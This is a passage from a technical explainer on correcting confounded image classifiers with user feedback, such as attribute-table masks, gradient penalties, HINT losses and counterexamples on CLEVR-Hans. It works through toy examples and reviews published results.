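An object appears in the heat map if at least one of its cells has a high enough score. The user can also choose the objects by hand. Stammer and colleagues preferred slot attention to the object detectors in earlier systems of this kind partly because it provides this link to the image.

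The class prediction determines which maps appear in the heat map, but not what each map looks like. Each map shows where a slot collected information in one round of attention, but the slot also contains information from earlier rounds. Locatello and colleagues suggest inspecting attention maps to see what a slot covers, but caution that using attention weights to explain predictions needs more work. A heat map of this kind locates the objects named in the table, but can't show which part of a cube's surface led the model to record "grey".

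### One scene with two objects

Take a scene with a large grey rubber cube and a large red metal cylinder, which belongs to class 1. Two simple functions can stand in for the trained reasoning module. One follows the true rule, and the other also requires the cube to be grey:

$$g_{\text{true}} = \sum_{k\neq l} \mathrm{large}_k\,\mathrm{cube}_k\,\mathrm{large}_l\,\mathrm{cylinder}_l,$$

$$g_{\text{grey}} = \sum_{k\neq l} \mathrm{large}_k\,\mathrm{cube}_k\,\mathrm{grey}_k\,\mathrm{large}_l\,\mathrm{cylinder}_l .$$

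Each word stands for the value of that cell in row $k$ or $l$. Both functions give 1 for this scene and 0 for the empty table. On the path from the empty table to the scene, every cell that is 1 in the scene has the value $\alpha$. For the true rule, the gradient at each of the four relevant cells is $\alpha^3$, which integrates to 1/4. The rule with grey has five relevant cells, and the gradient at each is $\alpha^4$, which integrates to 1/5.

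| Cell | Value in the table | Attribution under the true rule | Attribution under the rule with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1, large | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Object 1, cube | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Object 1, grey | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Object 1, rubber | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Object 2, large | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Object 2, cylinder | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Object 2, red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Object 2, metal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
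| All other shapes, sizes, colours and materials | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attribute table alone shows what the model recognised. If it listed the cube as a cylinder, the fault would lie in the concept module, and correcting the reasoning module would be inappropriate. Here every cell is correct, so this scene gives no sign of a fault in the concept module.

With a threshold of 0.1, both objects appear in the heat map under both rules. The two heat maps are identical and, as with the coloured digits, give the user nothing to correct. But the attributions differ in the cell for grey. A user who knows that colour should not matter for this class can mark that cell as irrelevant without marking the cube's shape or size.

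The scores from a trained network would be less tidy, and one scene might not be enough to tell whether colour is the problem. A small score for grey could be noise, or it could reflect a rule that the network uses in many other scenes, so the user would have to compare several explanations.

### What cell scores leave out

Suppose the cube in the scene is red, as it could be in the test set. The function with grey now gives 0 for class 1, and every attribution for class 1 is 0. The output is 0 because the cube is not grey, but the explanation doesn't show this. The gradient at the cube's grey cell is positive along the path, since adding grey would raise the output. But integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the cell and the baseline, which is always zero for an absent attribute when the baseline is all zeros. The user can therefore discover the confounder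 from scenes that the model gets right, but not from the class 1 explanation of a scene that it gets wrong.

The same limit hides rules that depend on something being absent. The model described earlier, which recognises classes 2 and 3 and assigns everything else to class 1, may already predict class 1 for the empty table. Its output for a class 1 scene is then no higher than for the baseline, so the attributions add up to zero and the explanation may be blank. Removing the negative values also hides evidence against a class, so if a metal sphere lowers the probability of class 1, the user won't see this in an explanation for class 1.

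The scores also don't specify a rule. A different function could pick the best-matching pair of objects and add 0.2 for each of the five cells used by the rule with grey. For the original scene, this function and the rule both give attributions of 0.20 in each of the five cells. But when the cube is red, the function's output falls only to 0.8, while the rule gives 0. The user therefore can't tell from the scores whether grey is necessary or just helpful. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

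Relations cause a further problem because they have no column of their own. To decide whether one object is in front of another, the reasoning module has to compare their positions. Suppose part of its score is the difference $p_1 - p_2$ between two position cells. Integrated gradients assigns $p_1$ to one cell and $-p_2$ to the other, and the negative value is then dropped. The explanation shows that one object's position matters, but not that the model compared it with another's. A user could mark position as irrelevant, but couldn't forbid "in front of" and still allow "in the left half of the image".

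The table has no column for counts either. If a class requires at least five small objects, the cells for "small" may all receive positive scores, but none of them represents the number five. In a scene with six small objects, the credit can be spread across all six, even though any one of them could be removed without changing the class.

Stammer and colleagues suspected that the Set Transformer has trouble with counting as well. On CLEVR-Hans7, training with corrections brought the symbolic explanations closer to the correct ones, reducing the error by 54% overall but by only 29% for classes 3 and 5. They attribute the smaller reduction to the need to count objects. But classes 4 and 6 also require counting, and their errors fell by 73% and 62%. Class 3 depends on a relation between objects, and class 5 takes precedence over class 6 when a scene satisfies both rules, so either of these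 could be the cause instead.

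## From "ignore the colour" to a loss term

A user who finds a positive score in the cube's grey cell can object in words, but training needs numbers. Stammer and colleagues convert the objection in two steps. First, a feedback mask records which cells of the attribute table the objection concerns. Then a loss term raises the training loss when the reasoning module's use of those cells conflicts with the mask.

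### Masks over table cells

The mask for an image has the same shape as its attribute table, 180 cells for ten slots, and each cell holds a zero or a one. For a single image, the user can fill it in by hand. The user can also state a condition $\varphi$, such as "if an image belongs to class 1, then one object is a large cube". The program checks the condition against the table $\hat z_i$ of each image and marks the cells it concerns. The mask for image $i$ combines all the feedback that applies to it:

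$$A_i = \bigvee_{\varphi:\ \hat z_i \models \varphi} A_i^{\varphi}.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", and $\bigvee$ is a logical "or" applied to each cell, so a cell is 1 if at least one applicable piece of feedback marks it.

The rows have no fixed order, so the program has to find the large cube in each table before it can mark its colour. If the concept module has misread the cube as a cylinder, the program finds no large cube and doesn't mark the colour.

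Feedback can have three scopes, and for an image of class $j$ the mask is

$$A_{i\,|\,y_i=j} = A_i^{\text{sample}} \vee A_j^{\text{class}} \vee A^{\text{all}}.$$

A sample mask corrects one image, a class mask corrects every training image of one class, and a global rule corrects every training image. On CLEVR-Hans3, the single global rule "grey never matters" marks the grey cell in ten rows of each of the 9,000 training tables, or 90,000 cells. Ross and colleagues' objection to using one mask for a whole dataset is weaker here, because a table column, unlike a pixel, means the same thing in every image. The objection still applies when a column matters for one class but not for another.

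Combining masks with "or" lets later feedback add marks but not remove them. If a user first declares colour irrelevant everywhere and then notices that one class depends on it, the formula cannot express the exception. The user has to withdraw the global rule and write class masks instead.

### One loss for each kind of feedback

Stammer and colleagues allow corrections to the heat map as well as to the table:

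$$L_{\text{expl}} = \lambda \sum_{i} r\big(A_i^{v}, \hat e_i^{h}\big) + (1-\lambda) \sum_{i} r\big(A_i^{s}, \hat e_i^{g}\big).$$

Here $A_i^v$ is a mask over image positions, $\hat e_i^h$ is the heat map, $A_i^s$ is the mask over table cells and $\hat e_i^g$ is the symbolic explanation. The function $r$ measures the disagreement between each mask and its explanation, and $\lambda$ divides the weight between the visual and symbolic parts. Training adds this loss term to the cross-entropy. Stammer and colleagues trained their two-part model with only the symbolic part of the loss term.

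For positive feedback, Stammer and colleagues chose $r$ to be a squared error:

$$L_{\text{pos}} = \lambda_s\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\big(A_{id}-\hat e_{id}\big)^2,$$

where $d$ runs over the $D$ cells of the table. They call this the HINT term, but it has no ranking of the kind that Selvaraju and colleagues used. For negative feedback, they applied the 2017 pixel penalty to table cells:

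$$L_{\text{neg}} = \lambda_s\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(A_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \hat z_{id}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{ik}\Big)^2 .$$

A one in the mask marks a cell as relevant in the squared error but as irrelevant in the gradient penalty. An "ignore grey" mask written for the gradient penalty would therefore teach the model to rely on grey if someone passed it to the squared error by mistake.

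A zero in the mask also has a different effect in each loss. It leaves the cell alone in the gradient penalty but sets a target of zero in the squared error. A mask for class 1 has four ones (large and cube in one row, large and cylinder in another) and 176 zeros, so this "positive" feedback also forbids everything the user did not mark. The user must therefore know the complete rule, as the user simulated by Stammer and colleagues did. Someone who knows only that grey is wrong can't fill in the other cells, and Stammer and colleagues used the gradient penalty for such feedback.

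They set $\lambda_s$ to 1000 for positive feedback on CLEVR-Hans3, 10 for positive feedback on CLEVR-Hans7 and 20 for the global rule about grey on CLEVR-Hans3. The technical appendix doesn't explain the hundredfold difference between the first two. The 20 is not comparable with either, because the published squared error averages over images while the gradient penalty sums over them, and because attributions and log-probability gradients have different scales.

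The squared error also has a problem with scale. Integrated gradients of a class probability add up to at most one, so four marked cells can't all reach a target of 1 unless negative scores elsewhere cancel the excess. Yet according to the technical appendix, the scores in the marked cells of class 3 of CLEVR-Hans3 missed their targets by only 0.52 in total after correction. That class has six relevant cells, so their scores must have added up to about 5.5 or more. The attributions were probably either rescaled or taken from the raw class scores instead of the probabilities. Either way, the target of 1 is a convention, and using the squared error again raises the question of how large the scores should be, which had led Ross and colleagues to avoid positive feedback.

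The two losses also cover different cells. Symbolic explanations leave out absent attributes and negative scores, so the squared error can't penalise a model for using grey as evidence *against* a class. The gradient penalty squares the derivative, so it penalises evidence for and against a class equally. It also applies to the grey cells of red objects.

Both losses contain derivatives of the model's output, so training has to differentiate a second time to reduce them. The code released by Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting changes one line of Captum, a library of attribution methods, to allow this.

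### A tie that the labels leave open

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the gradient penalty at work. Let $x_c$ be 1 if the scene contains a large cube and $x_g$ be 1 if it contains a large grey object. In training, the two are always equal: scenes of the class have $(1,1)$ and all others have $(0,0)$. The classifier is

$$\hat y = \sigma(w_c x_c + w_g x_g + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

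Consider two settings of the weights, both with $b=-2$.

| Scene | $(x_c, x_g)$ | $w_c=2,\ w_g=2$ | $w_c=4,\ w_g=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cube (training) | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| No cube (training) | (0, 0) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Red cube (test) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The two classifiers make the same predictions on all training data, so their cross-entropy is the same, 0.127 per example. Any pair of weights that adds up to 4 also gives these predictions and this loss.

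The penalty on $x_g$ does separate them. With two classes, the sum of the log probabilities is $\log\hat y + \log(1-\hat y)$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_g}\big[\log \hat y + \log(1-\hat y)\big] = (1-2\hat y)\,w_g .$$

For the first classifier, this is $(1-1.762)\times 2 = -1.52$ on the grey cube and $+1.52$ on the empty scene, so its square is 2.32 in both cases. For the second classifier it is 0, because $w_g$ is 0. If nothing else enters the loss, any positive weight on the penalty gives the second classifier the lower loss.

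But most training does include something else. The usual penalty on squared weights favours the classifier that uses grey, since $2^2+2^2=8$ while $4^2+0^2=16$. Suppose $\lambda_1$ weights the gradient penalty, $\lambda_2$ weights the squared weights, and the weights still add up to 4. The two penalties together are smallest at

$$w_g = \frac{4\lambda_2}{0.58\,\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2}.$$

Without feedback this gives 2, which is the first classifier. With $\lambda_1 = 0.05$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, it gives about 0.01. This value of $\lambda_1$ roughly balances the gradient penalty against the cross-entropy, as Ross and colleagues recommend. Standard regularisation can thus push a model towards a confounder, and a modest correction can outweigh that effect.

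The squared error also breaks the tie. If a user marks the cube as relevant and grey as irrelevant, integrated gradients on the grey cube give both inputs 0.38 under the first classifier and give the cube 0.76 under the second. The squared error is 0.53 for the first classifier and 0.06 for the second.

### Zero penalty at a probability of one half

The factor $(1-2\hat y)$ is zero when $\hat y$ is one half. The first classifier assigns exactly that probability to the red cube, so its penalty there is zero even though $w_g$ is 2. The red cube is the scene where the confounder harms the prediction, but if one appeared in training and the user marked grey as irrelevant in it, the mark would have no effect at first, and only the label would push the model in the right direction.

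The same happens with any number of classes. If $s_k$ is the raw score for class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \hat z_d}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_k = \sum_{k}\big(1-K\hat y_k\big)\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \hat z_d},$$

and every term is zero when all the probabilities are $1/K$, whatever the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, call this quantity certainty sensitivity. It is the rate at which an input moves the predictions towards or away from a uniform guess. With three or more classes, it can also vanish through cancellation. Suppose the model gives classes 1 and 2 a probability of one half each, and grey raises the score of class 1 by as much as it lowers the score of class 2. Grey then decides between the two classes, but the penalty is zero.

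A model can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming less certain instead of giving up the confounder. For example, halving all three numbers in the first classifier makes both weights 1 and the bias $-1$. The classifier still relies on grey as much as on the cube, but the penalty falls from 2.32 to 0.21. Cross-entropy rises from 0.127 to 0.313, so whether the change lowers the total loss depends on the weight on the penalty.

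Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, measured a related effect on a version of Decoy-MNIST in which the decoy fills half the picture. The gradient penalty reduced the median gradient size in the decoy half to 0.0023, but the gradients in the digit half shrank too, and the decoy gradients were still 26% as large as the digit gradients. A small gradient on marked inputs is hard to interpret without comparing it to the gradients on unmarked inputs.

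Other versions of the penalty become weak at different predictions. The gradient of the correct class's log probability is $(1-\hat y)\,w_g$ on the grey cube. It approaches zero as the model becomes confident, rather than at one half, and trained models are usually confident on their training data. At $\hat y = 0.88$, its square is 0.06, compared with 2.32 for the summed version. The summed version is therefore better for training examples the model already gets right, which is where a confounder normally shows up. Ross found the summed version slightly more stable than the log probability of the predicted class, though the results were comparable.

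### Attributes that jump from 0 to 1

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a rounded cell for grey is either 0 or 1. The gradient describes a small change that never occurs in the data. What matters is the whole jump, and for any smooth score $f$ it equals

$$f(x_c, 1) - f(x_c, 0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_g}(x_c,t)\,dt .$$

The penalty acts on the derivative only at the ends of this interval, where the training examples lie. A function can be flat at both ends and steep in between. Let

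$$h(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3,$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and has a slope of zero at both. Replace $x_g$ by $h(x_g)$ in the first classifier:

$$\hat y = \sigma\big(2x_c + 2h(x_g) - 2\big).$$

This classifier gives the grey cube 0.88, the empty scene 0.12 and the red cube 0.50, as before. Its gradient penalty is zero. A neural network can do this without a cubic, because the difference of two ReLU units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2t-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2t-1.5)$, is also flat near 0 and 1 and rises between them.

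Training might never find such a function, but Heo and colleagues give reasons to take the problem seriously. They studied regression with a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions, and required the derivative with respect to an irrelevant feature to be zero at every training point. The output still changed when that feature moved away from its training value, by an amount they could bound from below. The bound is small only if the functions are very smooth everywhere, which also limits how well they can fit the relevant features. They also trained a small network on points in a plane, with a penalty on the vertical direction. The boundary between the classes was close to vertical at all the training points but curved overall, and strong weight regularisation straightened it.

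Those features were continuous, and their training points were spread over a range. The penalty constrains the model even less on a table cell, because the data contain no values between 0 and 1. The squared error has an advantage here, because integrated gradients follow the path from the empty table to the scene and so cross the steep part. For the classifier with $h$, integrated gradients give grey a score of 0.40 on the grey cube, which the squared error would penalise.

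### When a class needs the forbidden colour

Suppose a user sees grey in the explanations for class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3 and replies "colour never matters". That reply marks all eight colour columns as irrelevant in every image, even though blue and yellow are needed to recognise class 3.

To see what a penalty does to an attribute that the class needs, consider a simpler class that contains all blue objects and nothing else. Half the examples are blue, and the classifier is $\sigma(w x_{\text{blue}} - w/2)$. Without a penalty, training keeps increasing $w$, and the probability for blue objects approaches 1. If the gradient penalty on blue has the same weight as the cross-entropy, the total loss is smallest at $w \approx 0.93$, and blue objects get a probability of 0.61. With a weight of 20, they get 0.54. The classifier still gets every example right, but with little confidence. In a harder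 task, evidence for the other class could easily outweigh so small a margin.

In the earlier example, the penalty removed grey completely because the model could use the cube instead. Here, blue has no substitute. A soft penalty redirects a model to another cue if one also fits the labels. Otherwise, it mostly weakens the model.

Class 3 is between these cases, since "a large sphere and a small sphere" is a partial substitute for its rule. It fits every image of the class but also some images of the other two classes. A model that switched to it would have the wrong rule for class 3, and the confounded validation gap might not show this because class 3 has no confounder, so its test images resemble its training images.

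A class mask is more selective because it marks colour as irrelevant only on images of class 1. But the penalty adds up the log probabilities of all classes, so on those images it also discourages the model from using colour to score class 3. A more precise version would penalise only the output for class 1. Ross and colleagues left this as an extension, and also suggested weighted masks and feedback on whether a feature should count for or against a particular class.

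"Grey never matters" avoids the conflict with blue and yellow, but it has a gap of its own. After rounding, every object has exactly one colour, so

$$\mathrm{grey}_k = 1 - \mathrm{red}_k - \mathrm{blue}_k - \mathrm{yellow}_k - \dots,$$

with all seven other colours on the right. Substituting this for the grey cell in the rule "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" leaves its output unchanged on every possible table. The gradient at the grey cell is now zero, and so is the penalty. The model has learned "a large cube of no other colour". Marking all eight columns would close the gap, but it would also forbid blue and yellow.

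Regularisation discourages this way round the rule. Suppose a linear score has to be 2 higher for a grey object than for any other. The weights with the smallest sum of squares are 1.75 on grey and $-0.25$ on each of the other seven colours, for a sum of 3.5. If grey must have a weight of zero, the other seven need $-2$ each, and the sum is 28. The penalty on grey may therefore work in practice even though it doesn't exclude the confounder in principle.

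### Deleting the column

An engineer could simply remove the grey column before training. In the two-input example, this leaves only the cube column, so the red cube gets the same prediction as the grey one. The engineer doesn't need to set $\lambda_s$, and the model can't use the removed column through a function with flat ends.

Deleting the grey column leaves the same gap as penalising it, since the other seven colours still reveal which objects are grey. Deletion is also harder than a penalty to limit to one class. Removing all the colour columns makes the rule for class 3 impossible to express, and removing them for class 1 alone would require a separate classifier for each class with its own set of columns. Ross preferred a soft penalty to removal because a person's marks may be imprecise, and a model under a soft penalty can still use a wrongly marked feature if the labels strongly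 support it. The model does so in the calculation with blue objects, though with less confidence.

Removing a correctly marked feature can also do harm. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a linear model trained on fewer examples than it has features. The target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and a spurious feature has the value $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Of the weights that fit this example, training picks those with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$ this gives the prediction $2z_1$, which ignores $z_2$. With $s$ it gives $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, the second prediction is closer to the truth, because $s$ carries information about $z_2$ that the training example doesn't.

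In another of Khani and Liang's examples, two spurious features both equal 1 in the single training example. The solution with the smallest weights gives each a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. They observed the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, where removing hair colour made the model less robust to whether the person wore earrings. A very strong gradient penalty should have the same effect in a linear model, since it also drives the penalised feature's weight to zero. A user who forbids one confounder therefore has reason to check the explanations again.

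### Randomising the attribute

The other alternative changes the data. Teso and Kersting's counterexamples keep the label and alter the component that the user rejected. In the two-input example, this method adds $(1,0)$ with the label of the class and $(0,1)$ with the label of the others. The labels are then enough to choose between the classifiers without a penalty, as the last column shows. Lower numbers are better in all three columns.

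| Classifier | Gradient penalty on grey | Squared error on the grey cube | Cross-entropy after randomising grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_c=2,\ w_g=2$ | 2.32 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| $w_c=2$, grey through $h$ | 0 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| $w_c=4,\ w_g=0$ | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Randomising compares the attribute's two possible values, so it doesn't depend on the slope at either. It also gives a training signal when the model assigns the red cube a probability of one half, where the gradient penalty is zero.

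Ross objected that such methods require someone to decide what a sensible change would be for each type of data. This is difficult for pixels, because recolouring a cube means rendering its highlights and shadows again. In an attribute table, it only means setting grey to 0 and another colour to 1. Changing both keeps one colour per object, so the model cannot infer from the other columns that the object was grey.

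The choice of replacement still matters. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, list three options: a random value, a chosen alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class. With a perfect confounder, the third option does nothing, because every large cube that is part of class 1's rule is grey in training. Random recolouring across all classes would be harmful, because it would turn the blue sphere of class 3 red while keeping the label, and could create a blue and a yellow sphere in an image of class 1. The recolouring has to stay within the scope of the feedback, for example by changing only large cubes in class 1, or by replacing grey only with colours that appear in no class rule.

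The effect of counterexamples also depends on the model that learns from them. Teso and Kersting tested linear classifiers on the small colour images with two equivalent rules. A classifier that minimised the sum of squared weights learned a mixture of both rules, and the counterexamples had little effect. One that minimised the sum of absolute weights, which favours using few features, moved clearly towards the rule the corrections were meant to teach. On the clothing pictures with corner patches, the gradient penalty reached about 85% accuracy, between the results for one and five counterexamples per image.

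Heo and colleagues replaced random changes with the worst ones. Their loss is

$$\sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $m_n$ is the mask of irrelevant inputs, $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, and $\kappa$ limits the size of the change. For a table cell, $\kappa = 1$ would cover the whole jump. The maximum is hard to compute exactly, so they approximated it by searching for a bad change or by calculating an upper bound on the loss.

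The search becomes unreliable when there are many irrelevant inputs. On the Decoy-MNIST version with half the picture marked, Heo and colleagues measured 15.1% accuracy without corrections, 72.5% with the gradient penalty, 67.6% with the search and 96.9% with both. On photographs of plant leaves with the background marked, accuracy for the worse of the two classes was 68.2% with the gradient penalty, 78.5% with the search and 76.7% with both. The search should be easier on a single colour column, which has only ten cells, but these experiments all used pixel masks. For Decoy-MNIST, Heo and colleagues also chose the settings on validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the label, and a user whose data all contain the confounder has no such images.

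## Why pixel masks fail and attribute masks help

Written out in steps, Stammer and colleagues' case for attribute masks runs as follows:

1. A feedback mask over pixels gives each position in the image a zero or a one.
2. An object's colour and its shape appear at the same positions.
3. A mask that marks the colour therefore marks the shape too, and a mask that spares the shape spares the colour.
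4. An attribute table keeps colour and shape in separate cells.
5. A mask over table cells can therefore mark the colour and leave the shape alone.

These steps are about what a user can express in a mask, not whether training with it repairs the model. On that question, the results of the 2021 experiment fit the argument much better on CLEVR-Hans3 than on CLEVR-Hans7.

### Colour takes one pixel, shape takes many

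Pixel masks fail because any set of pixels large enough to show an object's shape also shows its colour. The edges of a grey cube reveal more about its shape than the middle of a face does, so a user might mark the interior of each face as irrelevant and spare a thin band along the edges. But that band is still grey, and a network could use the colour there.

A single pixel can show an object's colour but not its shape. A correction that distinguishes single pixels from groups of pixels could use this difference, but a mask can't.

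Training also never uses a mask directly. It compares the mask with an attribution map. Suppose a network that relies on colour and a network that relies on shape have the same map on every training image $n$. Then

$$r\big(A_n, \hat e_n^{\,\text{colour}}\big) = r\big(A_n, \hat e_n^{\,\text{shape}}\big)$$

for every mask $A_n$, and no choice of mask favours the better network. Very fine maps might differ, with more weight on edges in one and on surfaces in the other. The Grad-CAM maps in the 2021 experiment were too coarse for that. Stammer and colleagues cut the last six convolutional layers from their network, a version of the standard ResNet34, to get finer maps. In the usual ResNet layout this still leaves only 8 by 8 cells for an image of 128 by 128 pixels, and they shrank the user's masks to the same size.

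### Colour channels and recoloured images

One objection is that a penalty on pixels doesn't have to use positions alone. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and a classifier that reads colour must treat these differently. Take a linear score

$$s = \sum_d \sum_c w_{dc}\,x_{dc},$$

where $x_{dc}$ is the brightness of channel $c$ at pixel $d$. A classifier that reads only the overall colour has the same weight for a channel at every position, so $w_{dc} = u_c$. A classifier that reads only shape has the same weight for all three channels of a pixel, so $w_{dc} = v_d$. The penalty

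$$\sum_d \sum_c \big(w_{dc} - \bar w_d\big)^2,$$

where $\bar w_d$ is the mean weight over the three channels of pixel $d$, is zero for the shape classifier and positive for the colour classifier. In a linear model, then, a penalty on pixel values can separate colour from shape without an attribute table.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, tried something close to this on ColorMNIST with inverted colours. They used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, and also penalised differences between the attributions of the three channels. For comparison they ran the 2017 gradient penalty and a method of their own, CDEP. It relies on contextual decomposition, which splits the activations in each layer into a part that comes from chosen pixels and a part that comes from the rest. CDEP penalised the contributions of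 single pixels, drawn at random from the area where digits usually lie, so that the network would have to use groups of pixels instead. The test accuracies, averaged over thirty runs, were:

| Training | ColorMNIST, inverted colours (%) | Decoy-MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2 | 60.1 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.2 | 99.0 |
| Expected gradients | 10.0 | 97.8 |
| CDEP | 31.0 | 97.2 |

All three penalties repaired the network when the confounder was in a corner of the image. When the confounder was the digit's colour, the gradient penalty had no effect on the network and expected gradients raised its accuracy only to chance.

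The linear example suggests why the channel penalty had disappointing results. The penalty acted on attributions, which are zero wherever the input equals the baseline. With a black baseline, the green and blue channels of a pure red digit therefore always get zero attribution, so the three channels can be equal only if the red channel's attribution is also zero. That would remove the shape along with the colour. Rieger and colleagues did not investigate the cause, so this is only a likely explanation.

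CDEP did better because it uses the difference between single pixels and groups of pixels. It gained about 31 points over the untreated network, which scored 0.2%. But on CLEVR-Hans3 the same penalty would make the class with a blue and a yellow sphere harder to recognise, because it discourages using any colour, not just grey.

The simplest remedy for ColorMNIST is to convert the images to a single channel. Rieger and colleagues concede that this would solve the task, but they kept the colours to measure how far a network relies on them. In CLEVR-Hans3, converting the images to greyscale would make blue and yellow hard to tell apart from other colours of similar brightness, and it would not reliably hide which cubes are grey.

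Recolouring is a stronger alternative. Someone with the CLEVR generator could re-render each class 1 scene with the large cube in another colour, and the network would then learn from the labels alone that the colour doesn't matter. Stammer and colleagues describe both channel penalties and counterexamples as "non-trivial and inconvenient", which is a claim about effort. They tested neither on CLEVR-Hans, so their experiment can't show that attribute masks beat recoloured images.

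### A direction in place of a column

An attribute table is not the only way to give an attribute a place of its own. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, looked for it among the internal activations of an ordinary network. The user sorts some images into those with the unwanted attribute ($t=1$) and those without it ($t=0$). If $a(x)$ is the vector of activations at a chosen layer for image $x$, the attribute's direction is

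$$h = \sum_{x}\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t_x-\bar t\,\big),$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ are the means over these images. The penalty is the squared slope of the output along this direction:

$$L = \big(\nabla_a f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2 .$$

Further training changes only the layers after the chosen one, because $h$ would otherwise lose its meaning. The user can also apply the penalty to a single class output, so that the model can still use the attribute for other classes.

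Two of their confounders affect the whole image. They brightened some X-ray images of hands and hid an almost invisible message in the least significant bits of some skin photographs. Two others cover only part of the image: a timestamp pasted into photographs, and shirt collars in celebrity portraits, which correlate with non-blonde hair. In their heat maps, the 2017 pixel penalty reduced the network's use of the timestamp and the collars, but it tended to fail on the brightness and the hidden message, where the network's attention moved to arbitrary features. The direction penalty reduced reliance on the confounder most consistently. These results support the claim about pixel masks on images unrelated to CLEVR.

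But the direction $h$ has to be right. Dreyer and colleagues added the artefact to clean images, recorded how the activations changed, and compared this change with $h$. For one network, the cosine similarity between $h$ and the average change was above 0.9 when $h$ came from the formula given here, and below 0.6 when it came from the usual method, which trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of images.

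The formula also picks up anything else that varies with $t$. Suppose a user wants the direction for "large grey cube" and takes all the examples with such a cube from class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3. Those images all contain a large cylinder too, so $h$ would partly point towards the cylinder, and the penalty would weaken the true rule. The user would need scenes from other classes in which a large grey cube appears on its own.

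This method needs far fewer labels than an attribute table, but the user has to suspect the confounder before sorting the images. With a table, the user can discover the confounder from the explanation.

### Where pixel masks work

When the confounder occupies its own pixels, masks work well and need little effort from the user. Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on images of digits and clothing with grey squares in the corners. Besides correct masks, they tried masks that covered only half of the correct region, and arbitrary masks, which marked a small rectangle containing neither the object nor the square. An arbitrary mask should make no difference. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a network trained without feedback.

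| Method | Digits: correct | Digits: half | Digits: arbitrary | Clothing: correct | Clothing: half | Clothing: arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 gradient penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Same penalty on Grad-CAM maps | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Same penalty on influence functions | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
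| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

As expected, the 2017 penalty and the counterexamples produce large gains with correct masks and almost none with arbitrary ones. The penalty also works with incomplete masks. On the digits, it needed only a few dozen marked images, while counterexamples needed considerably more. Most of the methods also repaired networks that had already learned the shortcut over 50 epochs of training. This is useful because users usually discover a fault after the network has learned it.

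CDEP improved the digit classifier almost as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones, so Friedrich and colleagues conclude that it fails their sanity check. The result also casts doubt on CDEP's 31% on ColorMNIST, because nobody has reported whether an equally strong but meaningless penalty would do as well.

Photographs are harder even when the confounder is separable. Many harmless lesions in a public collection of skin images have a coloured patch beside them. Rieger and colleagues trained networks with the patches marked as irrelevant and tested them on images without patches. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.87 without feedback, 0.89 with CDEP and 0.75 with the 2017 penalty. Memory limits forced them to train the penalised network on small batches, which may account for part of the drop. No method improved accuracy in the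 tests by Friedrich and colleagues, but the heat maps of a network corrected with the gradient penalty highlighted another possible shortcut, the dark corners of some photographs.

Friedrich and colleagues implemented HINT as a squared error between a Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant region. In 2021, Stammer and colleagues used the same kind of loss to correct their convolutional network. HINT failed on clothing even though the confounder was separable, so if this loss also fails on CLEVR-Hans, shared pixels may not be the only reason.

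### The 2021 experiment

A program, rather than a person, gave the feedback in the experiment. It outlined the objects relevant to the class in every training image for the convolutional network, and marked the cells of the true class rule for the two-part symbolic model. Both corrections used the squared error. Stammer and colleagues trained every model five times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest validation loss from each run. The validation images contain the confounders, so selecting by validation loss could not favour a version that ignored them.

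The table shows mean accuracies in per cent. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the five runs, and the gap is the confounded validation gap in percentage points.

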